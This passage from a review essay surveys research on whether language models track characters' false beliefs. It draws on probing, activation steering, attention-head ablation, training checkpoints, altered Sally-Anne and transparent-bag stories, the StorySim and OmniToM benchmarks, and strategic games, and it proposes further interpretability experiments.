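Li, Campbell and colleagues (*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, 2025) found that a model can represent one kind of information throughout a text in one form and only briefly in another. They gave models examples of a task, such as finding the opposite of a word, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer. They then copied the activation at the last colon, just before the answer, into a prompt that contained a new word and no examples. The model could then do most of the simple tasks. Copying activations from the "Q", the "A" or the line breaks into the same places in the new prompt had almost no effect on most tasks.

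Yet at each of these tokens, a linear classifier could identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks the examples came from. This was also true when the team compared only tasks with a shared vocabulary. The activations therefore contain information about the task for most of the text, but a representation that can make the model perform it usually appears only just before the answer. When a prompt required several tasks in a row, the activation at the colon could make the model perform only the first. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers.

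Li and colleagues found this in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and largely confirmed it in Qwen3. Two tasks that required counting words of a certain kind were exceptions in both families. Even after 32 examples, the copied activation recovered less than half of the Gemma models' normal accuracy, perhaps because the models spread the information over several tokens or layers. The team replaced the activation of only one token at one layer at a time, so they could have missed information spread out this way elsewhere too.

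The same could happen with beliefs. A probe might detect throughout Anna's story that somebody is mistaken, even though the model forms nothing that could produce the answer "tea" until it reaches the question. Decoding a belief partway through a story would therefore not be enough to show that the model could already use it.

Even if a language model represents a character's belief only when asked about it, the model could still be simulating her, because people may also simulate only what they need at the moment. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) proposes that when people simulate physical events, such as a ball falling through obstacles, they add an obstacle to the simulation only when it is about to matter, and may drop it later.

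### Emotions that return when a person is mentioned

The closest study of whether a model tracks a character's state between mentions is about emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model than most of those in the belief studies, write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vector for "calm", for instance, lets researchers measure how strongly the model represents calmness at any token.

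In 16 short texts, one person speaks about another who feels differently, and a later sentence mentions both again. When the word "her" referred back to a calm friend, the vector for "calm" was weak in the early layers and grew stronger in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed weak. The model had evidently linked each emotion to a person and retrieved it when the text mentioned that person again.

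The researchers then looked for a representation of a character's emotion that stays active when the emotion has no bearing on the current words. They wrote dialogues in which a character openly expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated, and trained a single probe on all of them to recognize 15 emotions. The probe was correct between 71% and 83% of the time in four of the five kinds of dialogue. In the fifth, where the character had an unexpressed emotion and discussed a neutral topic, it was correct 39% of the time, well above the 7% expected from guessing.

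Sofroniew and colleagues don't accept this as evidence of a persistent emotional state. When they ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and the passages it responded to most had little emotional content. They suspect the probe had learned peculiarities of their dialogues. If a persistent state exists, they think the model either encodes it in a way that linear probes can't read or stores it in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention heads can retrieve it when needed.

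They also found nearly perpendicular vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. When the other person starts to speak, each vector switches to representing the other person's emotion, and the same happens when the speakers are ordinary characters instead of a user and an assistant. A character who never speaks has no turn in the dialogue, so this finding doesn't show how a model would represent her.

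The results suggest where to look for Anna's belief, although an emotion that the text names is easier to track than an inferred false belief. The model may stop representing her belief while the narrator describes the stable and represent it again at the words "Anna comes back". A probe that read only the tokens about the stable would then miss it.

### A test in the middle of a story

A limited search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that probe for a character's false belief in the middle of a story with no question or statement after it. Such a study would be fairly easy to run with existing methods.

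The stories should include no instruction to track beliefs and should involve more than two drinks. Suppose Anna fills the flask with tea, Tom replaces it with coffee, and later he replaces the coffee with cocoa. In different versions, Anna leaves before the first change, between the two changes, or after both. The flask always ends up holding cocoa, but Anna expects tea, coffee or cocoa depending on when she left. A model that always picks the first drink, or always the last, would be right in only one of the three versions. The story would then turn to something else, such as snow falling in the yard, before Anna comes back and picks up the flask.

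At each stage, researchers would train one probe to identify the drink Anna expects and another to identify the drink in the flask. They would test the first probe on new stories in which Anna misses a change but someone tells her about it, since a probe that relies only on the time she left would fail. Adding a second character who leaves at a different time would show whether the model links the belief to Anna in particular.

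| Where the probe can read the drink that Anna expects | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| At all tokens after she has missed a change, including those about the snow | The model keeps her belief active |
| Only where the story mentions her or the flask again | The model retrieves or works out her belief when she becomes relevant |
| Only after someone asks what she believes | The model works out her belief on demand |

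To find out whether the model can use what it stored, the team could add the words "Anna thinks the flask holds" and stop these added tokens from attending to anything before the snow. The model would then have to complete the sentence using only what it had stored in the tokens from the snow onward. If it still answered "coffee" in the version where Anna left between the changes, those tokens would have held the necessary information before the question.

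That information might still be in pieces, such as the order of the drinks and when Anna left, which the model combines only when it reaches the question. The linear probe helps test this, because it generally can't work out her drink from such pieces unless the network has already combined them. The team should also block attention in the same way for "The flask actually holds". If the model can't complete that sentence either, the failure isn't specific to beliefs.

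Finally, the team could repeat everything with an opening instruction to track each character's beliefs, like the one Prakash and colleagues used. This would test whether the model represents Anna's belief before the question only when instructed to track beliefs.

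## How belief tracking arises in training

Any ability a language model has to track what characters believe comes from training, which consists mostly of predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Some psychologists think that children, too, learn to reason about beliefs partly from language, for instance from verbs such as "know" and "think". Researchers can use language models to test how much of this reasoning can be learned from language alone. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, ran such a test on GPT-3. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated it on 41 models with publicly available weights.

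### A book that moves while Sean is away

Both studies use the same 192 passages, which are variations on 12 scenarios. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, and neither of them speaks. In the false-belief version, she moves it while Sean is in the kitchen. In the true-belief version, Sean watches her move it and then goes to the kitchen. He leaves the room in both versions, so his absence alone doesn't indicate where he thinks the book is.

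Sean then comes back to read his book, and the passage ends with an unfinished sentence, either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". Each passage mentions both places twice. The researchers varied which place came first and which came last, so a model can't do well by always naming the first or the last place mentioned.

The measure compares the probabilities that a model gives to the two places as the next word:

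log odds = log p(box) − log p(basket)

If the model gives "box" a probability of 6% and "basket" 2%, the log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. A positive value counts as the answer "box", which is right if Sean missed the move, and a negative value counts as "basket". The log odds can also show a difference too small to change the answer. A model with log odds of 2 when Sean missed the move and 0.5 when he saw it would answer "box" both times, but would favor it less when he saw the move.

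By this measure, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 in 2022. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, which fits the trouble that Steele and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model had in separating belief from reality. Neither instruction tuning nor the number of training tokens made a significant difference. Still, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did better than the 32-billion-parameter version. Seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%.

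### What language statistics leave unexplained

People answered 82.7% of the same questions correctly. What the character had seen also changed people's answers more than it changed the answers of any of the 41 models.

Trott and colleagues then asked whether the models' log odds could account for the human answers. They predicted each person's answer from a model's log odds, the wording of the last sentence and the order of the places, then added whether the character had seen the move. This addition improved the prediction for every model, so the log odds did not capture everything that people infer from whether the character saw the move. The researchers conclude that language statistics can explain part of the human ability but not all of it, and that people may also rely on social interaction, experience of the world or something innate.

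The first half of this conclusion is more secure, because if a model learns some sensitivity to beliefs from text, then text is enough for that much. That these models don't match people shows only what they learned from their training text, and accuracy was still rising with model size. The sample also leaves out the strongest commercial models. The regression is also a demanding test. Log odds depend partly on irrelevant things, such as how common the word "basket" is, so they would leave something unexplained even if the model tracked beliefs as well as people do.

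The human score depends on which participants are counted. Of 1,156 people, Trott and colleagues kept 613 and excluded nearly all the others for failing questions about where the object was at the start and the end. Before any exclusions, accuracy was 55.8%. Dropping only the answers that named neither place raised it to 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's score. The team had set the exclusion rules in advance, and most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which suggests those people weren't paying attention. Attentive readers are probably the right comparison, but the rules also selected for people who had kept track of the object.

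Training on text could produce either simulation or bookkeeping, so even if language statistics explained the whole human effect, we would know where the ability came from but not which mechanism it uses.

### The pull of the word "thinks"

Both people and models were more likely to name the original place when the last sentence contained "thinks". One explanation is that a narrator who knows the book is in the basket would normally say that Sean *knows* it is there, so "thinks" suggests that he is wrong. Models could learn this from how people use the word. The effect in people was about midway between the smallest and largest effects in the models, so Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics could account for all of the human effect.

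Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on the same passages. They also checked that the passages don't appear in OLMo 2's training data. Their accuracies for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, the main stage of training on text, show how often each model chose the original place:

| Parameters | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw the move | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move |
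|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

A perfect model would choose the original place every time the character missed the move and never when he saw it. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chooses the original place 94% of the time when the character missed the move, but also 81% of the time when he saw it. With "goes to get", the first figure is only 54%, but the gap between the two conditions is 44 percentage points instead of 13. The "goes to get" results are therefore better evidence that the model responds to what the character knows.

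To test whether the word itself has this effect, Kouwenhoven and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B with the difference between its activations on the two wordings, averaged over every scenario except the one being tested. In layers 10 to 12, adding this vector to "goes to get" passages made the model better at false beliefs and worse at true ones, and subtracting it did the opposite. The vector pushes answers towards the original place regardless of what the character saw, much as steering pushed DeepSeek towards the earlier state in Zhu and colleagues' study. Researchers who compare questions with and without a word like "believes" might therefore find a direction for this association and mistake it for a representation of the character's belief.

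### Objects first, beliefs later

OLMo 2's developers also published copies of the models saved at many points during training, so researchers can see when each ability appears. According to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, OLMo 2 passed 80% on a grammar benchmark after 0.05% of its training tokens but did better than chance on false beliefs only after 12.5%. (They describe the second as taking 25 times as long, but these percentages make it 250 times.)

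*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compared belief tracking in the Pythia models, which were trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the OLMo 2 models, which were trained on 4 to 5 trillion. The Pythia models stayed around chance throughout training, even the one with 12 billion parameters. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite its 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in pretraining, which suggests that a model needs both size and a lot of text to track beliefs.

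Near the end of the 13-billion-parameter model's pretraining, accuracy suddenly rose on false beliefs with "goes to get" and, at the same time, suddenly fell on true beliefs with "thinks". Both changes are shifts towards the original place, so part of the apparent progress was a general preference for that place. That preference can't explain all of the progress, because by the end of pretraining the model still chose the new place in 90% of the "goes to get" passages in which the character saw the move.

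The team also tested whether the model had followed the events, using four other endings:

| Unfinished sentence | Right answer | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the story, Sean put the book in the | Box | Improves earlier than on beliefs and usually scores higher |
| At the end of the story, the book was in the | Basket | The same |
| The person who moved the book to the basket was | Anna | The same |
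| The person who put the book in the box was | Sean | Favours Anna throughout training |

The model therefore learns to track where things are before it responds reliably to what a character knows. This order fits the idea that the second ability depends on the first, but models also usually learn easier tasks before harder ones. Rivière and colleagues argue that a model should need to know who put the book where to answer the belief question. That seems too strong, because a reader who has forgotten who put the book in the box can still work out that Sean saw it there and missed the move.

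Anna moved the book herself, so she knows where it is. But when the passage ended with "Anna thinks the book is in the", the 13-billion-parameter model favoured the box. Its answers about Anna also shifted towards the box when Sean had missed the move, although what Sean saw has no bearing on what she knows. SymbolicToM, Sclar and colleagues' external tracker, would get this right because it records Anna as a witness to her own action, and a simulation of Anna should get it right too. The model's errors suggest that it represents somebody as being wrong about the book but doesn't reliably link the mistake to Sean. This is evidence against both readings, at least for this model.

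Even if belief tracking grew out of object tracking, that would favour bookkeeping only if both used the same mechanism for looking up places. Researchers could find the attention heads the model uses to answer where the book was at the start, disable them, and ask where Sean thinks the book is. If the model got Sean's belief wrong but could still retrieve other information, it would probably be treating his belief as a record of an earlier location. A simulation might also reuse parts of the network, but these should include the parts that draw new conclusions from the facts. The developmental study compares only answers, so it can't show whether the two abilities share a mechanism.

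### Separate heads for James's belief and for the facts

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, did look inside models during training, though an automated research system did most of the work. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and checked the results, while people chose the topic and could guide the work. The system used three kinds of question:

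| Name | What the model reads | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | The 2026 World Cup final is held in | New Jersey |
| Personal belief | James believes it is held in Los Angeles. In reality, the final is held in | New Jersey |
| Attributed belief | James believes it is held in Los Angeles. James thinks the final is held in | Los Angeles |

"Personal belief" is a confusing name for a question about reality, which tests whether the model still gives the fact it learned in training after reading that James believes something else. In Sean's story, both places are in the text and the model has to infer what he believes.

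To find the heads that matter for each kind of question, the system calculated an importance score for every parameter θ:

F = average of (∂s/∂θ)²

A parameter's score is high if a small change to it would strongly affect s, the log probability of the right answer. The system combined the scores within each attention head, excluded heads that mattered strongly for world knowledge, and tested the remaining heads by setting their outputs to zero.

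In Pythia-1B, disabling one head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on attributed beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the reality question was still 71%. Disabling three heads in later layers reduced accuracy on the reality question from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on attributed beliefs to 100%. Neither change made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, and disabling random heads had little effect.

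Without the three later heads, the model usually answers "Los Angeles" to either question, so these heads seem to counteract its tendency to give the answer stated in the text. The head in layer 4 may help to copy text rather than represent a belief. The question about James nearly repeats the sentence before it, so a head that finds the earlier phrase and helps to copy its ending would produce "Los Angeles". Replacing James's belief in the text with "The poster says" could test this. If the head mattered just as much there, it would not be specific to beliefs.

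The system repeated the test on versions of Pythia-1B saved between steps 2,000 and 143,000 of training. Accuracy on attributed beliefs was already high at step 2,000, about 1.4% of the way through, while accuracy on reality improved slowly. Disabling the heads had a larger effect as training went on, and disabling the three later heads removed most of the gains on reality made later in training. These effects are better evidence than timing alone because they connect each ability to particular components as it develops.

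It also reverses the order found with Sean's book, since the model could report James's belief before it could reliably set that belief aside. The two studies used different kinds of text, however. By the end of training, Pythia-1B was right about stated beliefs 83% of the time, but Rivière and colleagues found that it performed around chance on Sean's passages. A model that can repeat a stated belief evidently can't necessarily infer an unstated one.

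Wang and colleagues report similar heads in OLMo. In both OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, a single head in layer 2 mattered most for attributed beliefs. For the reality question, the automated system identified three heads in the smaller model and 25 in the larger one. The test across training used Pythia, so the OLMo results support the existence of such heads but not the account of how they develop. The same system produced both sets of results, and no independent team has confirmed them yet.

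Separate heads for James's belief and for reality would be consistent with a system of labelled records. But as in the router experiments, the model can answer every question without reasoning from the belief.

### Damage that spreads beyond beliefs

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, used a similar importance score to select the individual parameters that mattered most for theory-of-mind tasks. They excluded any that also mattered for ordinary text, then replaced the remaining selected parameters with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters this way substantially lowered its theory-of-mind scores, while changing random parameters did not.

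The tests include stories about a moved object or a mislabelled bag, such as a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Each false-belief story has three controls in which the character isn't mistaken, for instance because the label is correct. Across 14 Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, changing the parameters lowered accuracy by an average of about 9 percentage points on false beliefs and 13 on the controls. If the parameters were specific to false beliefs, accuracy on the controls should have stayed mostly the same.

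| Model | Fall on false beliefs (points) | Fall on controls (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.5 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 21 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0 | 22.5 |

Scores on false-belief questions fell more than scores on the controls in only five of the 14 models. The changes also made most models worse at MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and at repeating a passage word for word. The reported drops are probably somewhat inflated, because the team tried changing different proportions of each model's parameters and reported the proportion that caused the largest drop.

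Wu and colleagues trace the damage to rotary position embedding, which encodes where a token is in the text by rotating the queries and keys that attention heads compare. Changing the parameters disturbs these comparisons, so the heads attend to the wrong tokens. They found no comparable set of parameters in Jamba, a model that doesn't use rotary position embedding, and its average score rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.4%. Jamba's architecture differs in other ways, so the lack of rotary embedding may not be the only reason.

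A model that can't find its place in a story will struggle both to look up a record of Sean's belief and to gather what it needs to simulate him. The damage therefore shows that theory-of-mind answers depend on ordinary attention to the text, as both readings predict.

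## Story changes that break belief tracking

Researchers can make a model fail on false beliefs by damaging its parameters or by changing the story, which requires no access to the network. If Anna's flask were made of glass, for example, she would probably notice on her return that the drink had turned black. A model that follows her perspective should then no longer predict that she thinks it is tea.

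Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made changes of this kind to stories that Michal Kosinski had used to argue that language models may have developed a theory of mind. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly continued "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", with 99% probability. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too.

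| Change to the story | Wrong answer about the character's belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are see-through | The first container | 94% |
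| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The basket | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine solves a hundred small multiplications but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply.

These results come from a model from the early 2020s. The altered stories are also a poor test of newer models, because they have been public since 2023 and a model may have learned the answers. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn that developers can fix failures one by one without changing how the model works, much as one could add entries to a multiplication table. Newly generated stories are therefore better evidence about current models than the transparent-bag story.

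### A familiar story or a missing inference

GPT-3.5 might have recognized a familiar type of story and supplied its usual ending, in which someone looks for an object where it no longer is. The question about Mark is the best evidence for this explanation, because he moved the cat himself and the model didn't have to work out what he could see. OLMo 2 made the same mistake about Anna after she moved Sean's book.

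A different explanation is that models can track beliefs but don't infer what a character learns by looking. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding the missing steps of that inference to the text one at a time. The study used 14 stories, each with a mislabeled transparent container, and collected 20 answers per story for each wording. In the paper's example, a woman is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating.

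| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the transparent container and her reading the label | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models fail to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container knows what it holds. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% even with the last wording.

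That wording nearly states the answer, however. People can visualize something that isn't there but can recognize only what is, so "recognizes" implies that the woman knows about the ice cream. GPT-4 could evidently use that information once the text supplied it. It might also have favoured whatever the last sentence pointed to, which would be the ice cream when that sentence mentioned "what is inside" and the jam when it mentioned the label. But "visualizes what is inside" also points to the ice cream and raised accuracy only to 56%, so such a tendency can't explain the whole improvement.

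According to *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 study by Chani Jung and others also found that models could identify what a character perceived and still struggle to infer the resulting belief. The study added notes on what characters perceive to ToMi and to FANToM, a benchmark of conversations.

The two explanations are compatible. A familiar pattern could supply the default answer, and a model that doesn't infer what the woman learns by looking would have no basis for changing it. Pi and colleagues point out that their improved stories are no closer to Kosinski's originals than the ones GPT-4 failed, so similarity to familiar stories can't account for the improvement.

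Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, warn that altered stories are more complicated, and that a model can fail them because it doesn't understand transparent plastic or can't combine so many facts. They cite an experiment in which people also did worse on the altered stories, although the models were significantly less accurate than the people. Writing a scene down also changes it. In a puppet show, a label on a clear bag is one thing among many, but a narrator who mentions that Sam reads the label seems to imply that it matters.

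### Beliefs, events and objects in the same story

Length can also make a story hard to follow. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from difficulty with beliefs by asking different questions about the same events. Their program, StorySim, uses a storyboard to fix a few key events and generates the rest at random. Typically, eight characters move between six places over 100 events. The prompt includes the rule that characters in the same place see where the others go when they leave.

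Suppose Bob and Alice meet in room 3, and Bob sees her leave for room 1. Thirty events later, Alice moves to room 4 while Bob is elsewhere. Bob should still think she is in room 1. The main comparison uses a harder version with a third character, Charlie, who meets Alice again after Bob has lost sight of her.

| Type of question | What the model has to answer |
|---|---|
| Belief | Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is? |
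| Event | When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go? |
| Object | The event question again, with objects that something moves in place of the people |

The first two questions have the same answer. Getachew and Saparov asked GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models all three questions, with 100 stories per question. Every model did far worse on beliefs than on events. GPT-5.4 answered 81 of the event questions correctly, but its score on beliefs differed from that of the much older GPT-4 by only 9 percentage points. Twelve students who answered belief questions about StorySim stories averaged 96%.

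Since all three questions involve 100 events, length alone can't explain the gap. But the event question specifies which moment to look for, while the belief question requires the model to work out that this moment matters. The models may therefore have trouble finding the last thing that someone witnessed, whether or not the question concerns a mind. Researchers could check this by asking where a camera that follows Bob last recorded Alice. A model that did equally badly on that question would have a general problem with limited viewpoints, much as children who fail false-belief tasks often fail false-sign tasks.

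The object question doesn't make this comparison, because it leaves out both belief and viewpoint. It tests only whether models follow people better than objects. The GPT and Qwen models showed hardly any difference, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did much better with objects. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that some models reason more accurately about people.

Getachew and Saparov also argue that a model's score on events sets an upper limit on its score on beliefs. They support this by subtracting the number of stories in which only the event answer was right from the number in which only the belief answer was right. Let a be the number of stories with both answers right, b those with only the belief answer right, and c those with only the event answer right. Then

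b − c = (a + b) − (a + c)

This is the difference between the two scores, so a negative result means only that the belief score is lower. GPT-5.4 gave the right belief in 10 of the 19 stories where it got the event question wrong. The Qwen 3.5 models never did this, which better fits the idea of an upper limit.

In further experiments, GPT-4 often replied that it lacked the information, and DeepSeek's R1 often reached its length limit before answering. The most common other error was to name the room where the characters first met. In the simpler story, that would be room 3. A model that gives this answer has found the right meeting but missed that Bob saw Alice leave for room 1 at the end of it.

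Getachew and Saparov found no general tendency to name Alice's latest location, even when they varied how long she stayed in room 1, so these mistakes don't look like the pull towards reality that Steele and colleagues found in their stories about the cup.

Models that did well on one kind of question didn't always do well on another. OpenAI's o3-mini scored higher than every other model on questions about where one character believes another is, but lower than every other model on questions about what one character thinks another believes. Every model scored lowest on questions about goals, such as whom Bob is trying to follow. GPT-4 and R1 answered every question correctly when the program reproduced the Sally-Anne story, but when it generated random stories of the same length, GPT-4 answered 75% correctly and R1 answered 87%. This supports the explanation that the models rely on familiar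 patterns, although the random stories may be harder in other ways.

### Correct answers and wrong lists of beliefs

In OmniToM, a benchmark by Bawatneh and colleagues, a model reads a short story and, rather than giving a single answer, lists the facts, what each character believes about them, and what the characters believe about each other. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model can correctly say that Bob will look in the box, yet wrongly list him as believing that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see her move the ball, so he should believe that she thinks it is still in the box.

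The team compared the models' lists for 895 stories with reference lists. The score, F1, is high only if most of a model's entries match the reference and most of the reference appears in the model's list. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 61.6 out of 100. The models were better at listing facts than at listing what particular characters believed. In a second task, the models classified beliefs they were given. They did relatively badly at deciding whether a piece of knowledge was private, shared or public, with accuracies between 56% and 75%.

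The models that were best at listing which characters knew what had happened weren't always the best at answering questions. Gemma 3 27B had the second-highest score for its lists but correctly answered only 54% of the ordinary questions about the same stories, compared with 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed an absent character as knowing what had happened.

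The exact scores are less reliable than this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, but it scored only 73 when tested on 21 stories with human-written lists. GPT-5 judged whether two entries meant the same thing. Replacing it with Llama-3.3 70B raised scores by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking stayed much the same.

The lists don't directly show what the network stores, either. Writing a list is a separate task from answering a question, so a model might omit a belief that it would use correctly in an answer. Unlike SymbolicToM's graphs, a list written on request may not affect the model's answer to a question about Bob.

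### Predicting people and acting on the prediction

Riemer and colleagues argue in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) that most tests measure the wrong ability. Existing benchmarks measure *literal* theory of mind rather than *functional* theory of mind, which a model shows by how it acts with a partner. A test built for people can assume that the two occur together, because someone who correctly predicts another person's move will usually take it into account. In simple games with very simple partners, they found that models could be good at either one and poor at the other.

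*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on both sides. In its first game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models and 67 people played the employee against a program that adapted to their choices. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points per round, far less than people. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice and used that prediction to select its move, it earned 27.8, about as much as people. This looks like the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe, since the model could make useful predictions but hadn't been acting on them.

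Better prediction can't fully explain the higher earnings, though. The same prompt raised DeepSeek's earnings from 18.0 to 25.1 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4, although DeepSeek predicted the employer no better than chance and Gemini did worse than chance. Under the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek had chosen to work in only about 1% of rounds, so any prompt that made it vary its choices might have helped.

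GPT-5 matched people in this game without the special prompt. In rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead, it beat the human average at every level. It did better as the opponent became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. People had only three seconds per choice, so the comparison partly reflects time pressure, but GPT-5 clearly adapted to its opponents.

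These results are the best available reply to Riemer and colleagues, though an indirect one. They suggest that the gap between predicting and acting isn't a fixed property of language models. A second reply follows from Hu and colleagues' argument about added demands. Playing well requires both planning and a correct view of the opponent, so poor play doesn't show that the model lacks such a view. Asking what Noor believes tests more directly whether a model represents her belief.

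Riemer and colleagues could answer that a representation with no effect on action hardly counts as a belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use would give that answer some support. We can learn little about the transparent bag from the games, because neither game requires the model to infer what someone can see.

### Locating the failure inside the network

A model that answers wrongly about Sam's belief may still represent what she believes. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 answered "chocolate" when asked directly what Sam believed. But when Ullman asked what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58%, up from 14% in the original story, so the change to the bag had affected its predictions. This evidence is fragile, because an accidental double space in the prompt made "chocolate" the more likely answer again.

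The failure would also fit either account of how models track beliefs. A model that simulated the scene but left out the transparent plastic would put Sam in front of an ordinary bag, and she would believe the label. A model that kept a record of her beliefs and updated it only when she read or heard something would make the same mistake. SymbolicToM has the opposite flaw, since it treats a character who enters a room as learning even what is in a closed box there.

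Probing the altered stories might not answer the question, since the probes for Noor's belief became less accurate when the prompt changed slightly. An interchange intervention would be more informative. Researchers could take a story in which Sam "recognizes what is inside" a transparent bag of peanuts and copy the activations at those words into a run where she only "recognizes what it says" on a bag of popcorn.

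If the answer changed from "chocolate" to "peanuts", the copied activations would contain the snack. If it changed to "popcorn", they would contain something like "she knows the contents", and the model could find the right belief once it had that information. The second result would resemble the visibility lookback, and it would mean that the model fails to infer that she knows the contents from the fact that she looked.

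The team could test for simulation by adding that Sam needs something to melt for a cake and asking whether she takes the bag. With the copied activations in place, a model that reasons from her corrected belief should predict that she leaves it. A model that only corrected the entry for the bag's contents might answer "popcorn" but still predict that she takes it home to melt.
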